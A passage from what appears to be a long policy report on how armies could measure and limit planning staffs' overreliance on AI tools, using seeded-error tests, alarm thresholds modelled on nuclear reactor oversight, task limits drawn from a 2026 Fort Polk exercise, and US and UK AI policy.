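Fixed bands can also become outdated. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that reactors now have about half as many scrams a year as in the early 2000s. A limit that once picked out the worst 5 per cent of plants probably picks out fewer today. That is a reason to recalculate a band meant to identify outliers, but for bands based on accident risk, fewer alarms may simply mean safer reactors. The regulator's staff planned to revise all the indicators together, but after meeting the industry they chose to review them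 one by one instead.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A lower warning level catches more real declines but raises more false alarms. The table assumes that a staff normally misses 10 per cent of seeded errors, that its true miss rate then doubles to 20 per cent, and that each error is an independent test.

| Alarm when the staff misses at least | Chance of a false alarm (true rate 10%) | Chance of catching the doubling (true rate 20%) |
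|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 32% | 79% |
| 4 of 20 | 13% | 59% |
| 5 of 20 | 4% | 37% |
| 6 of 20 | 1% | 20% |
| 16 of 100 | 4% | 87% |

With 20 errors and an alarm at five misses, the brigade has few false alarms but overlooks a doubled miss rate nearly two times in three. There is a 25 per cent chance that three exercises in a row, a year and a half of testing at two a year, will pass without an alarm. With 100 errors and an alarm at 16 misses, false alarms are just as rare and the brigade detects the doubling 87 per cent of the time.

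A small headquarters can't easily plant 100 good errors in one exercise, but it can test in two stages. If the staff misses three or more of 20 planted errors, it gets 40 more, and the brigade acts only if the staff misses seven or more of those. The chance of a false alarm after both stages is about 3 per cent, and the chance of catching the doubling rises from 37 to 57 per cent. The drawback is that the staff must take a second test in about a third of the rounds in which nothing is wrong.

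Five brigades could instead pool their results and reach 100 errors with 20 each. Kenya's aviation regulator recommends pooling to small companies with little data. Pooling works well when the cause affects all the brigades, such as an update that makes the software's mistakes more persuasive. But if the miss rate doubles in only one brigade, the pooled rate rises from 10 to just 12 per cent, and an alarm set at 16 misses would go off only about 14 per cent of the time. That brigade's own alarm, set at five misses, would go off 37 per cent of the time. An army should therefore keep both the pooled alarm and the separate ones, and accept that the five separate alarms bring a 20 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in each round.

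All these figures are too optimistic if misses come in clusters. A staff may miss six errors in one exercise because it is tired and none in the next, so 20 errors planted in a single exercise provide less evidence than 20 spread over several.

The nuclear industry has faced the same shortage of data. Its closest equivalent to seeded errors is an indicator of how often staff in emergency drills classify the emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective measures for the public correctly and on time. The NRC estimated that a typical single-reactor plant would have about 60 opportunities a year to perform these tasks. It considered that too few for three separate indicators, so it combined them and counted results over two years. A brigade with 20 errors a year would have even less reason to calculate separate rates for bridges, fuel and enemy movements.

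The drill thresholds are a success rate of 90 per cent for white and 70 per cent for yellow. The NRC started from old inspection reports, which suggested 51 failures in 1,410 chances, or 96 per cent success. It used a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, set the thresholds one and three standard deviations below the average, and rounded them up. The NRC concedes that it may not have used the standard deviation rigorously. For 120 chances, the usual formula for a percentage gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which puts 90 per cent nearly four standard deviations below the average rather than one. If failures were independent, a plant whose failure rate doubled would fall below 90 per cent over 120 chances only about one time in ten.

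The experts who chose 90 per cent also considered it a suitably high standard in its own right. It is defensible as a minimum, but it gives little early warning, and a brigade that adopted it would have the same problem.

The regulator's test of another indicator, for radioactive releases, shows the tradeoff between false alarms and missed plants in real data. None of the six plants with good reputations crossed into white, and only four of the 11 with poor reputations did. The indicator raised no false alarms, but it missed nearly two thirds of the plants it was meant to find.

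### When indicators disagree

A headquarters that follows several indicators may want to average them into one score. In this invented example, higher scores are better:

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Catching seeded errors | 80 | 90 |
| Variety of plans | 70 | 80 |
| Planning without AI | 70 | 50 |
| Time to check | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 75 | 75 |

The average hasn't moved, although the staff has become much worse at planning without its tools. Even if the average had fallen, the commander couldn't tell from it whether the staff needed practice by hand, more reviewers or neither. Keeping the indicators separate also makes disagreements between them useful:

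| What changed | A likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Staff miss more errors and have less time per item | They are rushed | Whether they catch more with fewer items |
| Staff miss more errors but have as much time as before | They read less closely, or the errors are harder | Whether they still catch errors as hard as last year's |
| Staff miss fewer errors but reject more good advice | They distrust everything | Whether they can tell good advice from bad |
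| Teams' plans become more alike but outside graders prefer them | The tool found a better plan | Whether the teams considered alternatives |

Using several separate indicators produces more false alarms. If four independent indicators each have a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm per round, at least one will go off falsely in 15 per cent of rounds. Requiring two alarms at once would cut that to about 1 per cent, but a real decline in one skill might then never trigger a response. A single alarm should therefore lead to a step that takes little effort, such as another test, and more demanding measures should wait for confirmation.

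The nuclear regulator uses rules, rather than a total, to combine its indicators. The October 2024 version of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* sorts plants into columns by the colours of their indicators and inspection findings. A plant with all greens gets routine inspections. One or two whites in the same broad area of safety bring an extra inspection. One yellow, or three whites in the same area, bring a wider inspection and a meeting with a regional head. A single red counts as a serious problem even if everything else is green, whereas an average could hide it. A plant in the last column is not allowed to operate.

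*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision in January 2026 that accumulating white findings would no longer move a plant to the next oversight column. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) gives the staff's reasons: white findings are of low to moderate importance, no plant had moved up by accumulating them since 2015, and a presidential order had told the regulator to remove unnecessary burdens. The ten years without such a move may show that the rule was useless, or that plants fixed their second white finding quickly because a third would have moved them up.

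An army has less reason to drop such a rule, because the brigade does not have a decade of good results to weigh against signs of trouble. Suppose its officers miss slightly more errors, spend slightly less time checking and plan slightly worse by hand. Each change might be too small to justify a strong response, but together they would suggest that the staff is handing its work over to the software.

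### Responses and who orders them

The response should match the problem and the strength of the evidence. One possible scale for the brigade is:

| Evidence | Response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | A longer test, and retraining in whatever the staff got wrong | Brigade commander |
| A second test confirms the alarm | Slower review, with a second officer rechecking the important estimates | Brigade commander, who informs the division |
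| The misses are concentrated in one task, such as road tables | The tool goes off for that task until the staff passes a new test | Division commander |
| Several confirmed alarms, or a serious software error in an order already sent | The headquarters stops using the tool | Division commander, on the advice of an outside evaluator |

Retraining costs little but won't help officers who know how to check the tool's output but don't have time. Slower review gives them time but delays orders. Turning the tool off for one task leaves it available for others and sets a clear boundary, which matters with general-purpose software. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) argues that operators are likely to use a language model for tasks it can't handle when nobody has made clear which tasks it has been tested for.

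Suspending the tool can do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. In the earlier model of checking, a staff working without the tool produced fewer good plans than one that used it, even if the staff using it checked badly. The division should therefore look at the brigade's unaided scores before suspending the tool. If the staff can't produce a workable order by hand, the brigade needs slower review and practice first, or officers on loan from another headquarters.

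The brigade commander should be able to tighten the rules at once, but shouldn't be the only judge of whether they need tightening. Faster orders give the battalions more time to prepare, so the commander sees the software's benefit every day, while the harm from weaker checks may go unnoticed for a year. The commander also faces pressure from above to use AI. In a message that the War Department published, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told personnel that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". An officer who thinks the staff should use it less may expect a report saying so to be unwelcome.

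In the nuclear industry, companies collect the figures but the regulator, the NRC, decides what they mean. The NRC's *ROP Framework* describes how operators report every quarter and government inspectors check the data's accuracy. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the regulator voted on 25 March 2026 for changes that, together with other changes, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, so inspectors will have less time for these checks. An army could give the inspectors' job to evaluators from its training centres, who have no stake in how fast the brigade works.

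A good argument for leaving the decision with the brigade is that its commander knows the situation, and an outsider who turns off a tool during a battle could get people killed. The regulator's rules offer a compromise. Staff may depart from the prescribed response if the agency's top official approves each departure and tells the commissioners. Similarly, a brigade commander in combat could keep using a tool after an alarm, as long as the division learns of it and reviews the reasons afterwards.

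The army also has to decide when a warning ends. A staff whose true miss rate is still 20 per cent has a 63 per cent chance of missing fewer than five of the next 20 errors, so one good result is weak evidence of improvement. Under the NRC's rules, a plant whose indicator returns to green stays under closer oversight until inspectors have completed the follow-up inspection. The brigade could likewise keep the warning in place until a follow-up inspection is complete, or until the staff passes a longer test.

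Results have to go up the chain of command without reaching the enemy. The nuclear regulator publishes most of its indicators but withholds the details on security. A brigade's overreliance rate should also be secret, because an enemy who knew which headquarters rarely checked its software would know where to send false data.

### What defence organisations are known to track

Public Pentagon figures, such as the user counts for GenAI.mil, mostly measure how widely people use AI. The War Department has also counted tens of millions of prompts. According to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, the department has not disclosed error rates, accuracy figures or any internal assessment of the platform's output quality.

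The lack of evidence that the department monitors AI's effects on users may mean that it keeps its measures secret. A former senior military official who worked on AI for combat gave Defense One a simpler explanation. Because of the pace and urgency of deployment, he said, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". In November 2024, the DoD Inspector General recommended that the Pentagon's AI office publish a plan for creating "strategic performance measures". Those would have tracked progress towards the department's AI goals rather than whether a staff catches mistakes.

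The office that oversees the US military's responsible use of AI would have struggled to do this work. It had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a government audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Three people can write a standard for seeded-error tests but can't run the tests in headquarters around the world.

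Britain has published more about who is responsible. The foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), its directive on dependable AI, lists faster and more rigorous operational planning as a use of decision-support systems. According to UK Defence Journal, each major organisation in the ministry now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who oversees compliance with its ethical principles. These officers are obvious candidates to receive a warning from outside a unit's chain of command. If they can't already restrict a tool in a single headquarters, the ministry would have to give them that power.

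*Principles into Practice*, part of a set of British guidance prepared with the government's defence research laboratory, also calls for regular assessment of how a system performs and for reports of incidents and malfunctions. In the same set, *The UK's AI Principles* lists monitoring, reassessment and "risk escalation" among the possible parts of a review. These steps come close to linking measurement to response, but a system can pass every such check while the officers who use it get worse at catching its remaining errors. The ministry may go further in the second part of its directive, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, which *Supporting Resources* notes is not public.

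Neither the Pentagon nor the British Ministry of Defence appears to have published a warning level for a planning staff's reliance on AI. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, told Defense One that people must be able to critique what AI shows them and avoid being fooled by it, but he was describing an aim rather than a measurement programme. David Guthrie's essay for the Australian Army shows interest in warning signs but isn't evidence of what that army tracks.

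A headquarters that wants a warning level now would therefore have to set its own, probably without a good baseline. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to measure the share of a plant's emergency staff who took part in drills, it had no usable history, so it proposed a limit of 80 per cent. Some of its inspectors thought this too lenient to be meaningful, and the NRC agreed to test the limit in a pilot and adjust it if necessary. The brigade could likewise use five misses out of 20 as a provisional limit for its first year, and set a fixed date for officers from outside the brigade to compare the alarms with what they found when they investigated.

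## Limits that reserve tasks for people

An army that can't yet choose a sound warning level can still set task limits, because they need no baseline or seeded errors. Choosing which tasks to reserve for people is harder. The most detailed public account of a staff that tried comes from an American infantry brigade that trained at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026.

### Three orders at Fort Polk

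The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took AI tools to the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center, where units fight a resident opposing force. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the rotation for the Modern War Institute. The staff wrote three complete brigade orders, each in about 23 hours, and still left two thirds of the available time to its battalions. To keep that split at the same pace, a headquarters needs about 69 hours between receiving a mission and carrying it out. The fictional brigade has 36 hours, so its staff would have to finish the order in 12, almost twice as fast.

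The captains found AI most useful for work that took a lot of clerical labour and little judgement. When an order arrived from division, one tool extracted the stated and implied tasks, the constraints and the deadlines. Within an hour, the brigade sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing. Another tool turned the source documents into a draft mission analysis for officers to correct.

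The use they considered most important came later, twelve hours into one planning cycle. The lead plans officer stood at the map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the talk, and half an hour later a second tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's standard format. AI also drafted timelines and synchronisation tables, which staffs normally redo by hand each time the plan changes. The brigade's executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through 30 minutes early, and took them to a staff meeting.

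The plans officer built the courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking AI for any. The staff also kept AI out of setting the commander's intent, selecting the decisive operation, authorising fires, accepting risk and signing orders.

The software made mistakes that could have killed people. It got unit names wrong, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that units use to coordinate their advance), added control measures that were not in the original order, and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. An error of that size in the river crossing could mean the tanks reach the bridge after the enemy's reserve does. The captains report that section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated.

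They advise other brigades to use AI heavily for the five kinds of work where it helped them. They also want commanders to write the limits into unit procedures "before operational pressure tests them", name a validator for each type of product, and practise planning without the tools. They think a brigade that adopts AI without version control and named validators is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it.

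The captains were assessing their own practice, and no comparable staff planned the same missions without AI. They give no count of errors, and nobody planted errors to test the section chiefs, so the account can't show how many the chiefs missed. No figures support the claim that most brigades plan more slowly. The tools ran on a connected, unclassified network, which the captains regard as a weakness of the test.

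Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave a still more favourable account in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). He said a warning order took under half an hour and the battalions were ready 72 hours early, which let them rehearse and build extra obstacles. The staff also gained time for war-gaming. The defence held, but the brigade had also brought more than 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment, so its success is weak evidence of what AI contributed.

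Bell and the captains agree that people should develop the courses of action, but for different reasons. In an interview transcribed in Wright's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (2026), Bell says that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The captains argue that command responsibility can't pass to a machine, however capable it is. An army should record the reason for each limit, because Bell's would no longer apply if tests showed that a newer model could read terrain well, while the captains' still would. Bell writes the intent himself for the same reason the captains give, calling it "my responsibility".

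### What official rules cover

Official policy reserves few planning tasks for people. The best-known American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, and treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

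That phrase has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) recalls that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 on the grounds that the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. But the vagueness has caused confusion. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the policy contained no such requirement. If a colonel working on weapons requirements could misread the rule, a junior officer working through the night needs a plainer one.

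The directive does not cover software that ranks routes across a river, because such software is not a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call this a serious gap, because such systems shape a decision before a person sees it. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive and make a named individual accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations for lethal force. People would have to review every AI-generated target at each stage, developers would have to keep logs and readable records of the software's reasoning, and lawyers would review the systems as a means or method of warfare.

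Most of these proposals concern targeting, and some would not transfer easily to a planning staff. Naming a person responsible for each major decision would suit the brigade well. But legal review of every tool that influences a plan could cover anything from a course-of-action generator to a program that formats annexes. The Pentagon would need to specify which functions require review, such as ranking options or estimating enemy intentions, or reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless software.

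The directive's next version may settle some of this. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new version. Just Security had urged the Pentagon to clarify how the rules apply to AI agents that propose courses of action, since the existing categories don't fit them.

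Congress has concentrated on testing and on weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 assigned a Pentagon team to develop a standard way to assess AI models. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027, finished in June. It would require means of human intervention, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. An army could use those reports to write realistic seeded errors. But the committee would assign the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds, and Congress can still change the draft before passing it.

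The same draft contains a true task limit, which would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That rule can be applied without measuring a staff's overreliance rate, and better software would not relax it. The case for an absolute ban is unusually strong here because a single mistake could be catastrophic and could not be corrected in a later plan.

Even so, the ban would cover only the last step. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out. Software could therefore still influence which targets a president saw, even though a person had to order the launch. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had set a wider limit, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. A wider limit keeps people involved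 in more of the decision, but officials have to work out which of the thousands of things that inform a president are critical.

Britain's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers far more than weapons, but its published part does not appear to reserve any planning task for people. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A planner in a NATO headquarters can't tell from those principles whether Maven may rank courses of action before the staff has discussed them.

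### The official case for speed

American policy in 2026 mainly pushes the other way. In January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in which Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wants the newest models available to them within 30 days of public release. He argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

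There is a serious argument for moving quickly. An enemy who plans in six hours can attack a brigade that needs 12 before the brigade issues its order, and careful checking can't help a plan that arrives too late. Old models also make mistakes that newer ones avoid, so a slow approval process can leave staffs with the less reliable tool. Hegseth expects field trials, with feedback in days rather than years, to find faults that a long review would miss. Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has historically used too little AI.

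The Fort Polk captains partly share this view, warning that their advantage in tempo would vanish if Russian or Chinese staffs adopted AI faster or more effectively. But they expect governing the tools with discipline to matter more than adopting them quickly, and their experience supports that expectation more than it supports the strategy's wording. The brigade gained time because section chiefs knew what to check. Without those checks, it could have sent out the wrong travel times just as quickly.

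Task limits also have one advantage over numerical thresholds when AI models are updated often, because a rule that the commander must write the intent applies to every version. If a new model arrives every few months, a seeded-error result from the spring may not apply to the software the staff uses in the autumn.

Other parts of the strategy could weaken such rules. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law, which might include a service's planning rules. He also ordered measures of AI usage and mission impact, and future funding will depend mainly on them. A headquarters that reserves more work for people will report lower usage. Exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI also face a funding review. An exercise that compares planning with and without AI should meet that standard, but a commander might not want to have to argue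 that it does.

Readers of Trump's June memorandum disagree about how far it changes the limits on military AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to adoption first, and EPIC, a privacy group, states its view in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* points to new restraints, including protections against models with undetected flaws. The text supports both readings. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and holds commanders responsible for lawful use. It does not name any task that must stay with a person. The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy, not the memorandum.

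### Limits that change with the risk

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, proposes criteria that depend on context and risk instead of a fixed list of tasks reserved for people. A fixed list applies the same limits to a peacetime supply convoy and a river crossing under fire. Under CSET's proposal, commanders would authorise a decision-support system for a particular time, place and purpose, and would prepare their units to change its settings as conditions changed. CSET also recommends formal qualifications for operators in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and an officer in each unit who records software flaws and user mistakes.

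For the fictional brigade, such criteria might look like this:

| Task | Routine convoy | River crossing | River crossing, enemy may be feeding the software false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting the order | AI | AI | AI |
| Calculating march times | AI, with spot checks | AI, and an officer recalculates | People, from sources they have confirmed |
| Ranking routes | AI | AI, after the staff has made its own ranking | People |
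| Writing the intent | Commander | Commander | Commander |

The brigade keeps using the software for convoys, where a mistake usually wastes an hour, but not for tasks where a mistake could destroy a battalion. This is better than applying a single rule to every task. In the earlier model of checking, a fairly good staff that lost a tool that was right 80 per cent of the time ended up with 228 fewer good plans in every 1,000, so the brigade should have a strong reason for each ban.

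However, flexible criteria are harder to apply. Even with only four tasks and three situations, the table gives officers 12 entries to remember. Somebody also has to notice when the situation changes. A brigade that relies on software to detect deception may stay in the middle column while the enemy is deceiving the software. The last column requires the most manual work at the worst time, so it is realistic only for a staff that can still plan without AI.

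CSET warns that organisations may rely too heavily on these systems in extreme situations, when their tolerance for risk is high. Yet its proposal lets commanders adjust the settings to their risk tolerance, and a commander who is short of time will be tempted to loosen them. The brigade could reduce this danger by letting its commander move to a stricter column at once but requiring the division's agreement for a looser one. During a battle, the division might take an hour to reply, and the commander would have to plan under the stricter rule for that hour or break it and explain afterwards.

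### When the supplier sets the limit

In 2026 Anthropic tried to set its own limits on Claude, which American planners were using through Maven. Hegseth's January strategy called for models without usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications, and gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. In February the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over, among other things, the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. By March the Pentagon had declared the company's products a supply-chain risk.

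Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct contrary to the policy, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, advising suppliers in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

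There is a reasonable case for supplier limits. The company that trained a model may know of weaknesses that a buyer has not found, and it doesn't face a commander's pressure to finish an order quickly. Its terms also apply to every headquarters at once. But a company has no democratic mandate to decide how a country fights, and it may not be able to see what staffs do on classified networks. If it could switch off a model mid-campaign, it could leave a staff unable to plan. The government's objection to that power is sound whether or not Anthropic's limits were wise.

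A government could accept a contract term that forbids a use but refuse to let the supplier keep a switch that stops the software. Somebody would still have to enforce the term. The Pentagon could also adopt a supplier's limit as its own rule. Soldiers would then answer to their chain of command for following it, and the company would have no control over the system.

The dispute over autonomous weapons did not cover most of the problem a planning staff faces. A ban on using Claude in such weapons would not have stopped the fictional brigade from asking it to rank the routes or write the commander's intent. The staff would have to write the rule reserving those tasks for people, because suppliers sell general-purpose models to customers who do very different work and are poorly placed to write a rule that detailed.

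### An officer can sign what software decided

Task limits are easy to state but harder to audit than they appear. An inspector can see who signed the order and, if the brigade keeps version histories, which paragraphs came from a tool. But if an officer retypes a machine's draft, or reads its ranked list and then reaches the same conclusion "by hand", the record will show a human author.

In an extreme fictional scenario in Military Strategy Magazine, a commander facing drone swarms receives strike orders that software has already drafted, with a message that every minute of delay raises the risk to NATO forces by 42 per cent. She still has the authority to refuse, but to use it she would need a reason to doubt the figure and the time to find one.

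The Fort Polk captains' recommended wording leaves a similar loophole. It would prohibit AI from writing the commander's intent, the decisive operation or any product that needs a commander's approval "without explicit human validation". Read literally, this lets software write the intent as long as somebody approves it, which is much weaker than the captains' own practice of keeping AI out of that decision altogether. A brigade copying the rule should choose between the two versions. A rule that the commander writes the intent before seeing any machine draft is harder to satisfy by simply signing what the software wrote.

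An outside officer could also question the commander the day after an exercise, asking why the plan uses the forest tracks, which alternatives the staff considered and what new information would have changed the choice. A commander who made the decision should be able to answer without the slides. A good briefing from the software would supply answers too, but the test catches a commander who merely approved the top line of a table.

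### Clerical work can shape the plan

Most task limits assume that staff can separate clerical work from conceptual work. The captains at Fort Polk classed extracting implied tasks as clerical. But staff must understand what the mission requires to find a task that isn't stated in the order. If the tool frames the mission badly, the commander will build courses of action by hand for the wrong problem.

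Turning speech into a formal order has the same weakness. Suppose the plans officer says that a battalion should "grab the bridge and hang on to it". In Army doctrine, seizing a place means taking it by force, while securing it means protecting it from damage or destruction by the enemy. The software has to pick a verb, and the battalion will plan around that choice. The captains believe that the tool preserved the commander's thinking, and it may usually have done so. To confirm this, the officer who gave the talk would have to check the verbs in the draft as carefully as the travel times.

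The brigade also used AI to build its picture of the enemy. Drone sensors produced more than 25,000 reports in ten days, and the intelligence section processed all of them with a language model trained on its own procedures. At one minute each, reading 2,500 reports a day would take almost 42 hours, or most of four people's 12-hour shifts, so the staff had good reason to use the software. But the officers who stood at the map and built their courses of action "by hand" were relying partly on reports the software had selected to know where the enemy was. A rule about who writes the plan would not reveal a report that the software had wrongly set aside.

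Reserving analysis as well as choice for people would close this gap, but nobody has shown that human performance starts to fall at the boundary between the two, and a brigade that read every report would lose most of the benefit of the software. A less demanding rule would reserve the first attempt for people. Before anyone opens the software's summary, the commander and a few planners could read the division's order and write down its purpose, the main tasks and the two or three estimates on which the plan depends. An intelligence officer could read a random sample of the reports that the software ranked as unimportant.

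Bell used a rule of this kind for live-fire training. After watching a squad leader radio a team leader standing about ten metres away, he had every unit run its first attempts without digital systems and add them afterwards. In a headquarters, half an hour of planning before the tools were turned on would use about 4 per cent of the fictional brigade's 12 hours. It would also produce a dated page in the commander's own words, which an inspector could compare with the software's output.

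## Why the right threshold is hard to know in advance

### Plans have no answer key

An inspector who compares the commander's handwritten page with the software's output can tell who had an idea first, but not whether the idea was good. The outcome of the attack may not show this either. If the fictional brigade attacks along the forest tracks and fails because an unforecast storm floods them, its plan may still have been the best one available. The brigade might also win with a poor plan, for example by taking the main road when the enemy happens to be looking the other way.

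The result of one operation is weak evidence of how good its plan was. If good plans succeed 70 per cent of the time and poor ones 50 per cent, one success raises the chance that the plan was good from 50 to only 58 per cent. An army would have to fight about 40 separate operations to have a good chance of noticing that its plans had gone from good to poor.

In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff, a retired colonel and philosopher at the US Army War College, approaches this problem through a distinction between puzzles and mysteries, borrowed from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, which more data can help to find. Whether a blurred shape is a tank is a puzzle, so testers can measure how reliably software solves it. The enemy's intentions are a mystery, and so is which plan will work. For mysteries, Pfaff would judge the "fit" between the whole system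 of people, software, data and procedures and the conditions it operates in. A system fits well if it presents the situation clearly, produces plausible explanations, and corrects itself when events prove it wrong.

It is doubtful whether anyone can measure this well enough to set a threshold. Pfaff's longer *Fighting with Data* (2026) proposes 13 measures, which a staff would score again in every planning cycle to see how they change. One of them, for software that flags unusual enemy activity, has a standard formula:

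F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the software flags 40 movements as unusual and 30 of them really are, its precision is 75 per cent. If it misses 20 other unusual movements, it has found 30 of 50, so its recall is 60 per cent and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.67. Calculating F1 requires knowing which movements were really unusual, so it works only for puzzles, meaning questions whose answers can be established.

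For mysteries, Pfaff relies mostly on people's judgement of, for example, how well a hypothesis explains the evidence. He also wants software to have "cognitive resonance", meaning that its recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. But a staff that had stopped thinking for itself would probably also find that the software matched its expectations very well, so a high score could mean either an excellent fit or complete dependence.

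Pfaff concedes that a full assessment must wait until after the operation, and he asks whether a staff could ever know it had achieved a reliable fit. He settles for a fit that is good enough, meaning better than any competitor's. This aim is reasonable in war, but a peacetime brigade has no enemy to compare itself with.

His measures would be more useful as questions for outside graders who don't use the software and score each plan before anyone knows how it turned out. The graders could also run the same plan through a war game ten times, against different enemy actions, and count how often it works. That reduces the effect of luck, although the game can include only enemy actions its designers thought of.

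### The plan the staff would have made

Graders might agree that a plan deserves 60 out of 100 and still not know whether AI helped. The staff might have scored 50 or 70 without it. Nobody can settle this for a single plan, because a staff that planned the same attack again without AI would draw on what it learned the first time.

An army can answer the question on average if it keeps some teams unaided and chooses them by lot. In this invented example, a quarter of the exercises involve an enemy who tries to deceive the planners:

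| Average score | Teams with AI | Teams without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy behaves as expected | 76 | 66 |
| Enemy uses deception | 52 | 62 |
| All exercises | 70 | 65 |

AI raises the average score by five points overall but lowers it by ten when the enemy uses deception. Without the unaided teams to compare against, the army would see only that its staffs did worse against deception, which it would expect even without AI.

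Comparing AI-aided planning teams with unaided ones becomes less informative over time. Once most officers have used AI for years, an "unaided" team is made up of people who are used to having it. Its score shows how they would cope with an outage, but not how well they would plan if the army had never adopted AI. To measure that, the army would have to keep some officers away from AI for much of their careers. Few commanders would accept this, because those officers would be poor at using a tool that might save lives in a war. Having each brigade train unaided for three months at a time is easier to justify, but it can't reveal a decline that affects everyone.

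### When the software changes

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025), one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment remarks that AI companies make benchmarks obsolete faster than anyone can devise better ones. A headquarters faces the same problem with its thresholds. If a new model arrives every three months and the brigade holds its seeded-error exercise twice a year, every second model will be replaced before it is tested.

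A rule that was right for an old machine can become dangerous with a new one. Early pilots had to work constantly to keep an aircraft stable. Kahn describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots now keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. A 1930s rule requiring pilots to always hold the stick would cause crashes today. Similarly, requiring an officer to recalculate every march time might catch many errors made by one model but introduce more errors than it removes with the next model.

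The brigade can avoid some of this by keeping the same limit on harm and recalculating the acceptable overreliance rate for each model. In an afternoon, it could run a new model on 200 old planning problems with known answers. That would measure the model's error rate, but not how often officers catch its errors, which may be harder to spot than the old model's. Until the brigade has tested how often its staff catch the new model's errors, it should keep the previous model available and use the new one only for work that somebody checks in full.

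A threshold based on how well staff plan without AI is much less sensitive to model updates, because a fixed standard for planning by hand means the same thing whichever model they normally use.

### Harm that arrives years later

Pfaff retells a story about the Natufians, a prehistoric people who hunted gazelles. They learned that a herd needs only a few males, so they killed only males and preferred the largest. Smaller males fathered smaller offspring, and eventually the herd no longer provided enough meat. Every hunt had been sensible, and for a long time anyone measuring the meat brought home would have judged the practice a success.

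An army that relies on AI for planning could produce a generation of captains who never learn to write a movement table. Studies of skill loss in other professions are mostly short and can't show how such officers will plan ten years later. If the army discovers that these captains plan badly only when they run their own headquarters, eight years after training, seven more yearly intakes will have trained the same way.

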